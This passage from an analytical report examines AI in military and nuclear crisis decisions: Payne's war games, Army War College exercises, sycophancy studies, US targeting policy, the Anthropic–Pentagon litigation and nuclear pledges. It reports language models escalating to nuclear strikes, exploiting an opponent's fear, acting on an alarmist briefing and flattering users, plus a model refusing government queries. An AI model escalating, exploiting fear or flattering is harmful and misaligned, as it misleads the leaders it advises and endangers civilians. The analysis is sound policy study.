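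The models' forecasts are the part of Payne's games most like advice, because a leader would want to know what the enemy will do next. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2's 59 per cent and Gemini's 51 per cent. These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because all of conventional war fits between 40 and 100 on Payne's scale. A model that predicted a border probe (50) would be counted as accurate even if the enemy launched an all-out conventional war (100).

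The forecasts were also wrong at some of the worst moments. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and judged that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking", because an earlier nuclear threat had come to nothing. Claude predicted at most a demonstration blast, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won. A proud president already inclined to press on would probably have welcomed Claude's forecast.

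### Army War College exercises

Few studies have looked at people taking AI advice during a crisis game. In the student-run nuclear experiment described earlier, people followed a false warning more often when the AI had been reliable before. Staff at the US Army War College have watched officers and students use AI over several hours of planning, which is closer to how a headquarters works.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe two exercises from July 2025 that used Donovan, a system from Scale AI. In one, a game about the Pacific, Donovan ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Instructors had discouraged one team from using it at the outset, and the team turned to it as soon as the rules allowed. Its first plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. Half an hour into play, the team realised that the plan could not work, yet one member still defended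 it: "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

Psychologists call this effect anchoring, but one officer's remark can't show how common it is. Staff also cling to bad plans written by humans, and the exercise had no comparison team working from a flawed human plan.

The other exercise dealt directly with escalation. Army strategists in training had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyber-attack, and the policy they eventually proposed was far less aggressive than Donovan's initial recommendation. This counts against the idea that people simply adopt an AI's aggressive advice, at least when they have time to argue and no one is in danger. It also suggests that the AI's first answer was more dangerous than the strategists' final policy, which is a concern because a leader with ten minutes to decide may hear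 only the first answer.

The students never considered how the attack might bear on Taiwan, and Donovan did not raise it. The omission shows that an AI may not point out what its users have overlooked unless they ask. The evidence doesn't support Wilcox and Metcalf's broader conclusion that such systems can't reason their way to a possibility that nothing in the prompt suggests, and that no prompting would help. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about China and Taiwan, and someone could have asked Donovan what the group was overlooking.

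Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. They report that separate work with the staff of US Army North found language models unreliable at calculation, reasoning about geography and remembering earlier parts of a long task. They recommend that staff think a problem through before consulting the AI, and that officers' training include deliberately making models fail. They also advise officers to work without the tool for a while if it starts to weaken their understanding of a plan.

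### Agreement with a leader's framing

Language models tend to agree with what a user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were much more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions, and even more so when the user wrote in the first person. That finding suggests that "I think they are about to attack" is a worse way to consult an AI than "Are they about to attack?", but a frightened leader is unlikely to ask the neutral question. The paper also cites work in which agreeable models made people more confident without bringing them closer to the truth.

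The role that a prompt gives the model can matter even more. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model agreed with the views put to it 93 per cent of the time when the prompt set up a chat with a casual friend. Agreement fell to 5 per cent with a neutral prompt and to 2 per cent when the prompt described the model as an expert giving an honest assessment. Those percentages would not carry over to a war room, but the experiment suggests that whoever writes the standing instructions for an AI crisis adviser could reduce flattery considerably, and that a leader's aides could increase it just as easily.

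A subtler problem is that the briefing itself can contain fear. In one of Payne's scenarios, the models were told that the enemy was preparing a massive first strike and that the side that hesitated would face total annihilation. Gemini treated this as true and had launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. The briefings also introduced pride by describing leaders who cared about their image and allies who were watching for weakness. In one game Claude wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide" would see that pressure could defeat it, and then chose several tactical nuclear strikes. A model can reason like this without emotions of its own, simply by taking the briefing at face value, and in a real crisis the people writing the briefing may be frightened or proud themselves.

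### AI as a check on misperception

The hopeful case is that AI could help a leader question a briefing that treats a rival's defensive alert as aggression. When two governments each misread the other this way, they are caught in what scholars call the security dilemma. Showing the leader that the rival may be afraid might stop the escalation.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is planning to attack, and then learns that the rival has moved its missiles out of their bases. A state planning an attack would do this nine times in ten. If the leader assumes that a state with no such plan would do it only one time in ten, the chance of an attack rises to

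(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69 per cent

But a state that merely feared being attacked might also hide its missiles, perhaps eight times in ten. In that case the chance is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22 per cent

The leader can then infer almost nothing from the movement of the missiles. The adviser can help just by asking what a frightened rival would do, even without knowing the rival's intentions. Neither the AI nor anyone else has good data for the "eight times in ten" figure, so asking the question is more useful than any precise answer.

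Claude did this in one of Payne's games. Given the same first-strike briefing that Gemini acted on, it began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It had noticed that the scenario described high confidence, while another part of the briefing rated the intelligence as only moderate, with significant gaps. It reasoned that acting on flawed intelligence could cause the war it was trying to avoid. Three turns later it wrote that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated.

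But later in that game, Gemini responded to Claude's patience by de-escalating too, and Claude then gradually raised the pressure until it won. In the game where Claude expressed concern about "every rival worldwide", it had also identified that both sides were in a dangerous spiral, and it escalated anyway. A player that recognises an opponent's fear can calm the opponent or exploit that fear. Payne's rules rewarded exploiting it, and a leader who asks an AI how to win a crisis would be giving it a similar task.

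Payne also suggests that the lack of fear may be dangerous. The models' responses mostly described tactical nuclear weapons as just another instrument, without the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev. An AI adviser might therefore calm a leader who fears being struck first, but it might also calm one restrained mainly by fear of nuclear war.

To test whether an AI adviser can act as a check on escalation, researchers would need to give human players an alarming briefing and randomly assign them no adviser, an AI that recommends actions, or an AI that only asks questions about the rival's motives. The rival should really be planning an attack in some of the games, because otherwise an adviser that always urged calm would look wise every time. Until someone runs such an experiment, the best evidence for AI as a check is that a model can sometimes produce the right doubts. The European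 workshop gives little reason for confidence that a proud leader would listen to them.

### Singer's three routes to war

Singer thinks much of this research focuses on the wrong danger. He expects leaders to keep the nuclear decision for themselves, so he describes three ways AI could make them more likely to choose war.

One way AI could make escalation more likely is through an arms race driven by the belief that the winner takes everything. In older races, a country could be well behind and still feel reasonably safe. Germany launched 17 large warships between 1908 and 1912 while Britain launched 29, and the German fleet remained a serious threat. China has about 600 nuclear warheads and the United States about 3,700, and China still deters an American attack. Singer argues that leaders fear a rival who gets ahead in AI might stay ahead permanently. A government that expects to become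 permanently weaker has a reason to confront its rival now. His argument depends on what leaders believe, so it could hold even if AI never gives anyone such a lead.

Miscalculation could also lead to escalation. Nobody can measure the quality of an enemy's military AI the way satellites can count ships and missile silos, and Singer notes that arms races encourage people to exaggerate. In the 1950s, many Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but neither existed. Before the First World War, generals thought that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker, which made striking early seem wise, and the result was four years of stalemate. Singer sees a similar belief about AI today. He adds that fake images have already misled leaders of nuclear powers, and that opposing military AIs may first meet in a real conflict, before anyone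 has been able to test how they interact.

The last is shorter warning time, which Singer attributes to boost-glide hypersonic missiles such as Russia's Avangard. A rocket lifts the weapon, which then glides and manoeuvres at a lower altitude than an ordinary long-range warhead, so ground radar detects it later. Infrared satellites can still detect the launch, so the president mainly loses independent confirmation from radar and early knowledge of where the weapon is going. Singer says AI helps steer these weapons, but much of the lost time comes from their flight path, so limits on AI alone would not restore it.

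Singer supports these mechanisms with historical comparisons but does not estimate how much AI adds to any of them. They are plausible partly because they depend so little on the technology itself. For example, a leader can start a war over an imagined AI gap without consulting an AI.

Singer's confidence that leaders won't defer to AI is less convincing. A reader of his article replied that leaders will still consult it, even if only as one adviser among many, because few people would ignore an adviser that knows more than any human and answers at once. That seems right, and it connects deference to warning time, which Singer treats separately, because a leader with less warning has less time to question the AI's advice or ask anyone else.

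## Rules proposed for human control of strikes

Commanders who approve strikes must already follow their own armed forces' policies and the law of war. Both predate software that can nominate hundreds of targets a day, and neither sets a minimum time for reviewing each target.

### Directive 3000.09 and its gap

The main American policy on weapon autonomy, Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons twice, but it doesn't ban any type of weapon. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. They check that commanders can exercise appropriate judgement, that tests were realistic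 and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request instructions.

Many weapons don't need this approval. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against sudden or massed attack, such as Patriot and AEGIS. For other weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent, but not the legal review.

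Software such as Maven seems to fall entirely outside the process. If an officer approves a building that Maven nominated and a crew fires a missile at its coordinates, a person has selected the target, so the missile needs no senior review. The officials don't examine the software that nominated the building either. The directive requires testing and clear displays for functions that point out or rank targets when they are part of a weapon, but not when they run on a headquarters computer.

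The 2023 version appears to still be in force. The Congressional Research Service treated it as current policy in its 2026 primer, and a law passed in 2023 requires the defence secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any change.

The Pentagon's priorities have changed more than Directive 3000.09 has. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that directs the department to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board might be able to waive parts of the directive, which is policy, not statute. The strategy's premise is that moving too slowly is riskier than using AI that does not yet behave quite as intended.

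The training that optimists recommend is harder to keep up to date when new models are deployed rapidly. If a supplier released a model every two months and a unit retested its operators once a year, the operators would work with six models between tests, and what they had learned about one model's mistakes might not apply to the next.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

The law of war applies whatever software an army uses. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, sets out the law on attacks most fully. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they accept its central principles as customary law.

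Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and to cancel the attack if they learn that the target is civilian. Under the treaty, attackers must also presume that a building such as a school is civilian when in doubt. Since 2023, the Pentagon's law of war manual has included a broader presumption that covers both people and objects.

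The treaty places the duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These duties can therefore apply to the officer who sets a confidence threshold as well as the one who approves each strike, which helps address Wood's concern that control may belong to whoever writes the criteria. But lawyers judge a decision by the information reasonably available at the time, so a commander who relied on a file with wrong information may have acted lawfully, even if someone else in the same government knew it was wrong.

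Human Rights Watch argues that these duties also require adequate testing, because attackers have to foresee the effects of their methods. It says armies are deploying AI before anyone has reliably established how it behaves, and that withdrawing a faulty system later is not enough.

The argument for testing the software is strongest when commanders rely on it. An officer who independently verifies every nominated target can comply with the law even if the software is poor, because its errors only waste time. If the officer checks less because the software is supposedly accurate, he or she needs good evidence of that accuracy, so an army that wants quicker reviews needs more testing to justify them.

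### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also try to limit how armed forces use their software, as Anthropic did in contract talks with the Pentagon in early 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude language models for all lawful purposes, and Hegseth's strategy had already called for "any lawful use" terms in AI contracts. Anthropic refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were too unreliable to run weapons without human involvement.

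Hegseth responded on 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The designation barred Anthropic's products from defence contracts, but American forces reportedly still used Claude within Maven during the Iran campaign.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, defended the designation on CNBC on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that Anthropic's terms prohibit "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. He argued that weapons developers are part of the department's supply chain, so software they cannot use for that work puts the supply chain at risk. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits Anthropic defends, and a ban on battlefield management would be hard to reconcile with Claude's use in Maven.

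The courts have split. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic that was based on a law about sabotage by adversaries. She called it "unlawful retaliation" for the company's public criticism (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order still allows the Pentagon to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

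On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a different law, which covers risks from "any person", not just adversaries, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic* (2026). The court found that the department had skipped required procedures but that this did no harm.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the ruling, describes the evidence behind it. Researchers at one government agency had found that Claude would not answer some of their questions, and Anthropic had warned that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The court's majority thought it reasonable to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought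 the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

That evidence looks weaker in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by another law firm, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

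Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, suppliers can refuse the Pentagon's terms, but they can lose the business of every defence contractor as well as the Pentagon's. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the ruling could affect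 other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with military needs.

Suppliers know how their models fail, which is the best argument for letting them set limits. The best objection is that nobody elected them and they usually can't see the classified operations in which forces use their products. The Pentagon reasonably fears a refusal in the middle of an operation, but that fear applies much less to a contract term officials read months earlier, because they can plan around it or buy from someone else. The appeals court accepted both the possible refusal and the contract term as evidence of the same risk.

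Even a complete victory for Anthropic would do little to strengthen human review of strikes, because neither of its limits stops Claude from ranking targets for an officer to approve. OpenAI, which reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, published contract language that bars the use of its AI to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That wording adds little to existing policy, since Directive 3000.09 does not ban any weapon.

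### A moratorium, separate rules or general principles

Human Rights Watch goes much further than either company. It has joined a campaign of more than 300 organisations in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states ensure that these systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, and that they work at a speed and scale within their users' mental capacity. States would also have to ensure that humans do not merely give formal approval to life-and-death decisions that are automated in practice.

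That last condition directly addresses the critics' main worry, but it is unclear whether the proposal covers some uses. Software that flags an outdated file is probably not the basis for a strike, but software that marks a tank on drone video might be, even if an officer can see the tank. If "explainable" means that someone can trace exactly how a neural network reached its answer, the moratorium might never end. A looser standard, such as linking every nomination to evidence that a reviewer can open, would be achievable.

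A moratorium also harms civilians if it blocks software that would have prevented some mistakes, such as those caused by out-of-date spreadsheets. Human Rights Watch's case therefore depends on AI doing more harm through speed, scale and misplaced trust than it prevents through better records. That is plausible for systems like Lavender, but doubtful for software that mainly keeps no-strike lists up to date.

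Blanchard and Bruun consider whether states should treat decision support and autonomous weapons together. The main legal concern with an autonomous weapon is whether its user can foresee and control its effects, while with decision support it is whether people rely too much on the software when they make legal judgements. They identify three options: adding decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons, starting a separate process for it, or taking no specific approach. They think any of these is defensible and that the choice depends on political will. They recommend that states consider a separate process and draw on lessons about human oversight from the weapons talks.

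Joining the existing talks on autonomous weapons would save years of setting up new ones, but diplomats who have struggled to agree on those weapons might not welcome a broader subject. A separate process could address issues such as workload and database quality, which hardly arise once an autonomous weapon is in flight.

Some international commitments already cover AI advice. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, expressly includes decision-support systems. It calls for senior oversight of high-consequence uses, auditable methods, clearly defined purposes, testing throughout a system's life and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's 2021 principles also call for traceable and reliable AI under clear human responsibility. NATO bought its own version of Maven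 in 2025, so those principles now apply to a working targeting system.

Neither document is legally binding or sets numerical limits, so an army could endorse both and still give reviewers 20 seconds per target. Human Rights Watch complains that such general language about responsibility may obscure duties that states already have. Even general commitments have limited support. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries at a military AI summit in Spain in February 2026 signed its declaration, and that the United States and China did not.

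### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have made more progress on autonomous weapons. Most of the talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. In September 2026 the parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems, according to an AFP report in Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

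In October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution calling for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists five votes against: the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's resolutions in December. These resolutions cannot force states to negotiate.

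The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. Its members gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". It wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

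The new mandate goes beyond discussion and requires the experts to produce a text. That text could be another voluntary declaration. The United States, Russia and Israel all belong to the convention, so any of them could block a binding version in 2028.

Even a strict treaty might not cover AI advice, because the usual definitions of an autonomous weapon exclude systems that need human approval. It could also encourage armies to keep weapons outside the treaty by having someone approve each target after a few seconds, which would add little judgement. To prevent this, the experts would have to define what counts as human intervention, including the time and information a person needs. Broader UN discussions of military AI, which Human Rights Watch addressed in June 2026, covered decision support, but they were informal exchanges, not treaty negotiations.

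### Safeguards inside a headquarters

Armed forces don't need a treaty to change how their own staff review targets. The headquarters described earlier, where ten reviewers work eight hours a day and need 20 minutes to check a target properly, shows how the main safeguards would work.

A cap would limit each reviewer to 24 full checks a day, the number that fits into eight hours at 20 minutes each. It would need to be paired with a minimum review time, because a hurried officer could otherwise approve all 24 targets in ten minutes. Without the cap, a minimum would leave a growing backlog and tempt staff to bundle targets, as Hill and Gerras predict. The software could enforce both rules by rejecting early approvals and timing each target separately, but it could not detect whether the officer spent the 20 minutes thinking about the target.

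More time helps little if the file is wrong. Many armies already prefer a second source before a strike, but a second source adds little if it relies on the same faulty record, as the extra reviewers at Minab did. Staff should therefore record where each source got its information, as well as how many sources agree.

Outdated records take less work to prevent. The database could give each entry an expiry date and, once it passes, block a strike until someone has examined a recent image. Renewing entries for 1,000 fixed sites every 90 days means checking about 11 sites a day, which would take one analyst less than four hours at 20 minutes each. A rule like this could have exposed the outdated label on the Minab school well before the war, if analysts had to attach the new image and couldn't just extend the date. People move and change phones, so information about a person may need to expire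 within hours.

A rule could also require reviewers to record why they think a target is lawful and which evidence they opened. If this takes a minute per target, the ten reviewers can check about 229 targets a day instead of 240. Reviewers may start pasting in the same sentence each time, or ask a language model to write it. Automatic records of which images they opened, and for how long, are harder to fake.

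Audits can show whether the review of targets works. An auditor could re-examine a random sample of approved targets, but the sample would have to be large. If 100 approvals contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent, or about 7 wrongful strikes a day if 240 targets are approved daily. Lowering that upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 approvals with no errors. Auditors can learn faster by planting errors in live campaigns, as proposed for exercises, much as airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. The system would then have to make it impossible to strike a planted site, even if every reviewer approved it.

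A list of judgements that software must leave to people is the hardest safeguard to write down. In British targeting practice, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. In the article's example, a commander responsible for many deaths is also secretly discussing a ceasefire. Killing him might be lawful and still wreck the talks, and no formula determines how to weigh the strike against the talks. The article proposes that allied governments agree on which judgements should remain human before they fully integrate the software.

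To leave such a judgement to the officer, the interface could show the expected deaths without marking them as within limits, and ask the officer whether this target justifies them. The officer could still approve without thinking, but would not start from the machine's conclusion.

These safeguards do little to strengthen the power to refuse a strike. Many airlines let either pilot call off a landing, and the other pilot has to comply. A headquarters could similarly let any reviewer put a strike on hold until a more senior officer has examined the objection, and forbid superiors from rating reviewers by how many targets they approve. This power should be limited to stopping strikes, because the earlier veto example showed that a power to order strikes against the software's advice is much more dangerous.

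| Safeguard | Which of the four tests it serves | Cost in speed | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on nominations per reviewer | Time | High for long lists, unless the army adds reviewers | Partly, if it publishes numbers of reviewers and strikes |
| Minimum review time | Time | High, since it applies to every target | Only with access to system logs |
| Independent second source | Information | Minutes to hours, depending on whether a sensor has to look again | Only with access to target files |
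| Data-expiry check | Information | Low for fixed sites if staff update them before a war | Partly, by comparing struck sites with commercial satellite images |
| Logged reasons | Responsibility | About a minute per target | Only with access to the logs |
| Audits with planted errors | Information, responsibility | Low if planted cases are a small share of the total | Yes, if independent auditors publish the results |
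| Judgements reserved for humans | Responsibility, power to refuse | Moderate, higher for politically sensitive targets | Only the written rule, not how officers apply it |
| Right to put a strike on hold | Power to refuse | Low unless reviewers use it often | Partly, if the army publishes the number of holds |

Rules on human review are much harder to verify than limits on missiles, because satellites can count silos but can't measure how long someone spends reviewing a strike. Armies also have good reasons to keep target files secret. One partial solution is for them to publish a digital fingerprint of each day's logs. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to the logs would produce a different one, so investigators who obtained the logs could tell whether anyone had altered them. It could not show that the original entries were truthful.

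### If rivals refuse to slow down

Most of these safeguards take time, and critics usually object that an enemy without them will strike first. A War on the Rocks article calls this logic incomplete but not necessarily wrong. It argues that democracies gain allies and public support by showing restraint, and would lose both if they removed human oversight to keep up. That may be true over decades, but the article offers no evidence that allies choose partners by how carefully they review targets, and its argument would not reassure a brigade under fire.

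Slow review need not delay a planned campaign much. Checking 1,000 fixed targets for 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. Fourteen reviewers could do it in three eight-hour days, and the 2003 targeting cell had more than 2,000 people. Real reviews may take longer because skilled analysts and fresh images are scarce, but analysts can do much of the work before a war.

The law requires an army to protect civilians regardless of its enemy's conduct, so an enemy's attacks on civilians don't justify its own. The rules on precaution are more flexible because what is feasible depends partly on the military situation. The law therefore allows quicker checks before a strike on a launcher about to fire than before a strike on a warehouse.

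The War on the Rocks article also aims to improve oversight without giving up speed. AI could cite relevant precedents, warn about allies' concerns or act as a "live red team", a critic that challenges each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The article concedes that questioning a machine can use up the time it saved, and a red team that reads the same outdated database would miss the same errors. The red team would be most useful for finding problems that reviewers can check quickly, such as a satellite image that conflicts with a building's label.

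The objection that reviews take too long remains strongest for mobile targets in a war between well-armed states. A missile launcher may drive away during a 20-minute review, and an army that lets several launchers escape each day may lose its own soldiers or cities. Rules can allow for this by varying the check according to the target. Two minutes of live video may be enough for a launcher in an open field, while a strike on a house needs a full review and a second source, however urgent it seems.

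Such exceptions can become common, because a commander under pressure can call almost anything urgent. The 2023 directive's waiver for urgent military need already has this weakness. An army could limit misuse by requiring a named senior officer to approve each use of the shorter check, and by having auditors compare the number of cases called urgent with the number of targets that were about to move or fire.

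## Rules proposed for nuclear and crisis decisions

An army could set a minimum time for reviewing each target, but no government seems to have published anything as specific about AI in a nuclear crisis. Governments have made a few short pledges that humans will stay in control, and the pledges differ in how much of the decision they cover.

### What governments have promised

Britain, France and the United States made the broadest pledge in 2022, promising to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warnings and briefings a leader relies on. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, quotes almost the same words but attributes them only to Britain and France.

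The best-known pledge covers only the use of nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). China's summary of the meeting, reproduced in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*, contains the same pledge but omits the American summary's line about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

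Journalists have sometimes made the Lima pledge sound broader than it is. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. An AI system that interpreted satellite warnings would break the pledge as the article describes it, but not as the two summaries describe it.

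That December, Biden signed the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. Section 1638 states that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*). It names three safeguards: the way weapons function, the checks that an order is genuine, and "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". Read literally, the last protects the human steps that carry out a president's decision. The section assumes the president makes that decision but does not regulate how. It uses "should" rather than "shall", requires no reports and sets no penalty.

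The same section supports using AI in early-warning networks and planning, as long as the military takes care that AI doesn't put strategic weapons at risk. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, confirms in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision allows AI in early warning while leaving final authorisation to humans.

| Commitment | Warning and intelligence | Options for the leader | The decision | Carrying it out |
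|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | Human involvement in critical actions | Human involvement in critical actions | Human control | Human involvement in critical actions |
| United States and China, 2024 | Not covered | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| Section 1638, 2024 | Welcomes AI, with care | Welcomes AI in planning, with care | Assumes the president decides | Positive human actions |
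| UN resolution, 2025 | Human oversight of command systems | Human oversight, if the software is part of a command system | AI must not start the decision on its own | Human oversight of command systems |

The General Assembly adopted the resolution in the last row by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea were among the nine that voted against it, according to United Nations records. Every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*.

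Russia's position is the hardest to establish. The resolution quotes no Russian pledge on AI, and Russia does not appear to have matched the American and Chinese statement, although in May 2024 a US official publicly urged both Russia and China to make one. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president but does not limit the software that informs him. Russia's vote against the resolution is little evidence of its position, since Britain, France and the United States voted the same way despite their own pledges. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports that the United States objected that a companion text on military AI could lead to a "global governance regime", but gives no Russian explanation.

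Diplomacy since then has not narrowed the gap. The 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) notes. At a December conference on the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, 75 states called for full human control of them. All nine nuclear-armed states stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

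### What the pledges leave open

Suppose that one AI system reports a 90 per cent chance that an attack is under way, another summarises intercepted messages as hostile, and a third produces three options that all involve nuclear weapons. The president picks one, and officers transmit the order. This would satisfy both the Lima statement and Section 1638, even though software had determined almost everything except the choice among the three options. The British and French pledge would require people to take part in the earlier stages, but an officer's glance at each output might count as "involvement".

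This loophole matters in practice because, according to Amoroso and colleagues, nuclear-armed states have not ruled out using AI to identify launches, detect preparations for a launch or select a response. Detecting preparations is probably the most dangerous of these uses, because a forecast that an enemy will launch tomorrow might lead a president to strike first.

None of the pledges covers conventional strikes, which can also lead to nuclear war. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones reportedly damaged a Russian radar station that detects incoming missiles. Under its doctrine, Russia could use nuclear weapons after an attack on sites that its nuclear response depends on. Nothing suggests that AI was used to choose the radar, but software that ranks radars by their value to air defence could recommend such a site without accounting for its nuclear role.

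Armed forces already keep lists of sites that they may strike only with special permission. They could add warning radars, nuclear command posts and missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads to these lists, and have the targeting software block strikes on them until a political leader approves. This would slow attacks on missiles that might be firing conventional warheads at friendly troops. It would also give a frightened or angry leader one more decision to make, but it would prevent a targeting officer from starting a nuclear crisis by accident.

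### Limits on AI in attack warning

The simplest proposal is to keep machine learning out of attack assessment. Amoroso and colleagues give three reasons for caution besides the time that checking takes. A high accuracy score doesn't predict how a system will respond in a particular case. Small changes to an image, which an enemy might make deliberately, can cause errors no person would make. And officers may be unable to find out why the system raised an alarm.

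A state that sincerely but wrongly believes it is under attack may claim self-defence, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake justifies the use of force. This question would be far more serious after a false alarm from an AI system than in the cyberattack cases where lawyers mostly discuss it.

A complete ban would also rule out software that might prevent false alarms, for example by recognising the reflected sunlight that misled Soviet satellites in 1983. And it would do little to reduce fear of an attack, since Soviet officials drew up Operation RYaN's alarming indicators without any AI.

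A requirement for independent sensors is more promising. Take the satellites from the earlier Petrov example, which detect 99 per cent of attacks and raise one false alarm in 10,000 hours. Add a radar that detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in one hour in 1,000. If the chance of an attack in a given hour is one in a million, a satellite alarm alone implies a 1 per cent chance of an attack. If both sensors report one, and their errors are unrelated, the chance is

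(0.000001 × 0.99 × 0.95) / (0.000001 × 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.0001 × 0.001) ≈ 90 per cent

If a single AI model processed both feeds, its mistakes could make a tenth of the satellites' false alarms show up in the radar results too. An attack reported by both would then have only about a 9 per cent chance of being real, but officers would still see what looked like two separate confirmations. The rule therefore has to require separate processing as well as separate sensors.

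An independent radar helps a frightened leader most when it contradicts the satellites. If the leader puts the chance of an attack in that hour at one in a thousand, the satellite alarm raises it to 91 per cent. If the radar then shows no missiles when they should be within its range, the chance drops to about 33 per cent, which is still alarming but gives the leader a much stronger reason to wait.

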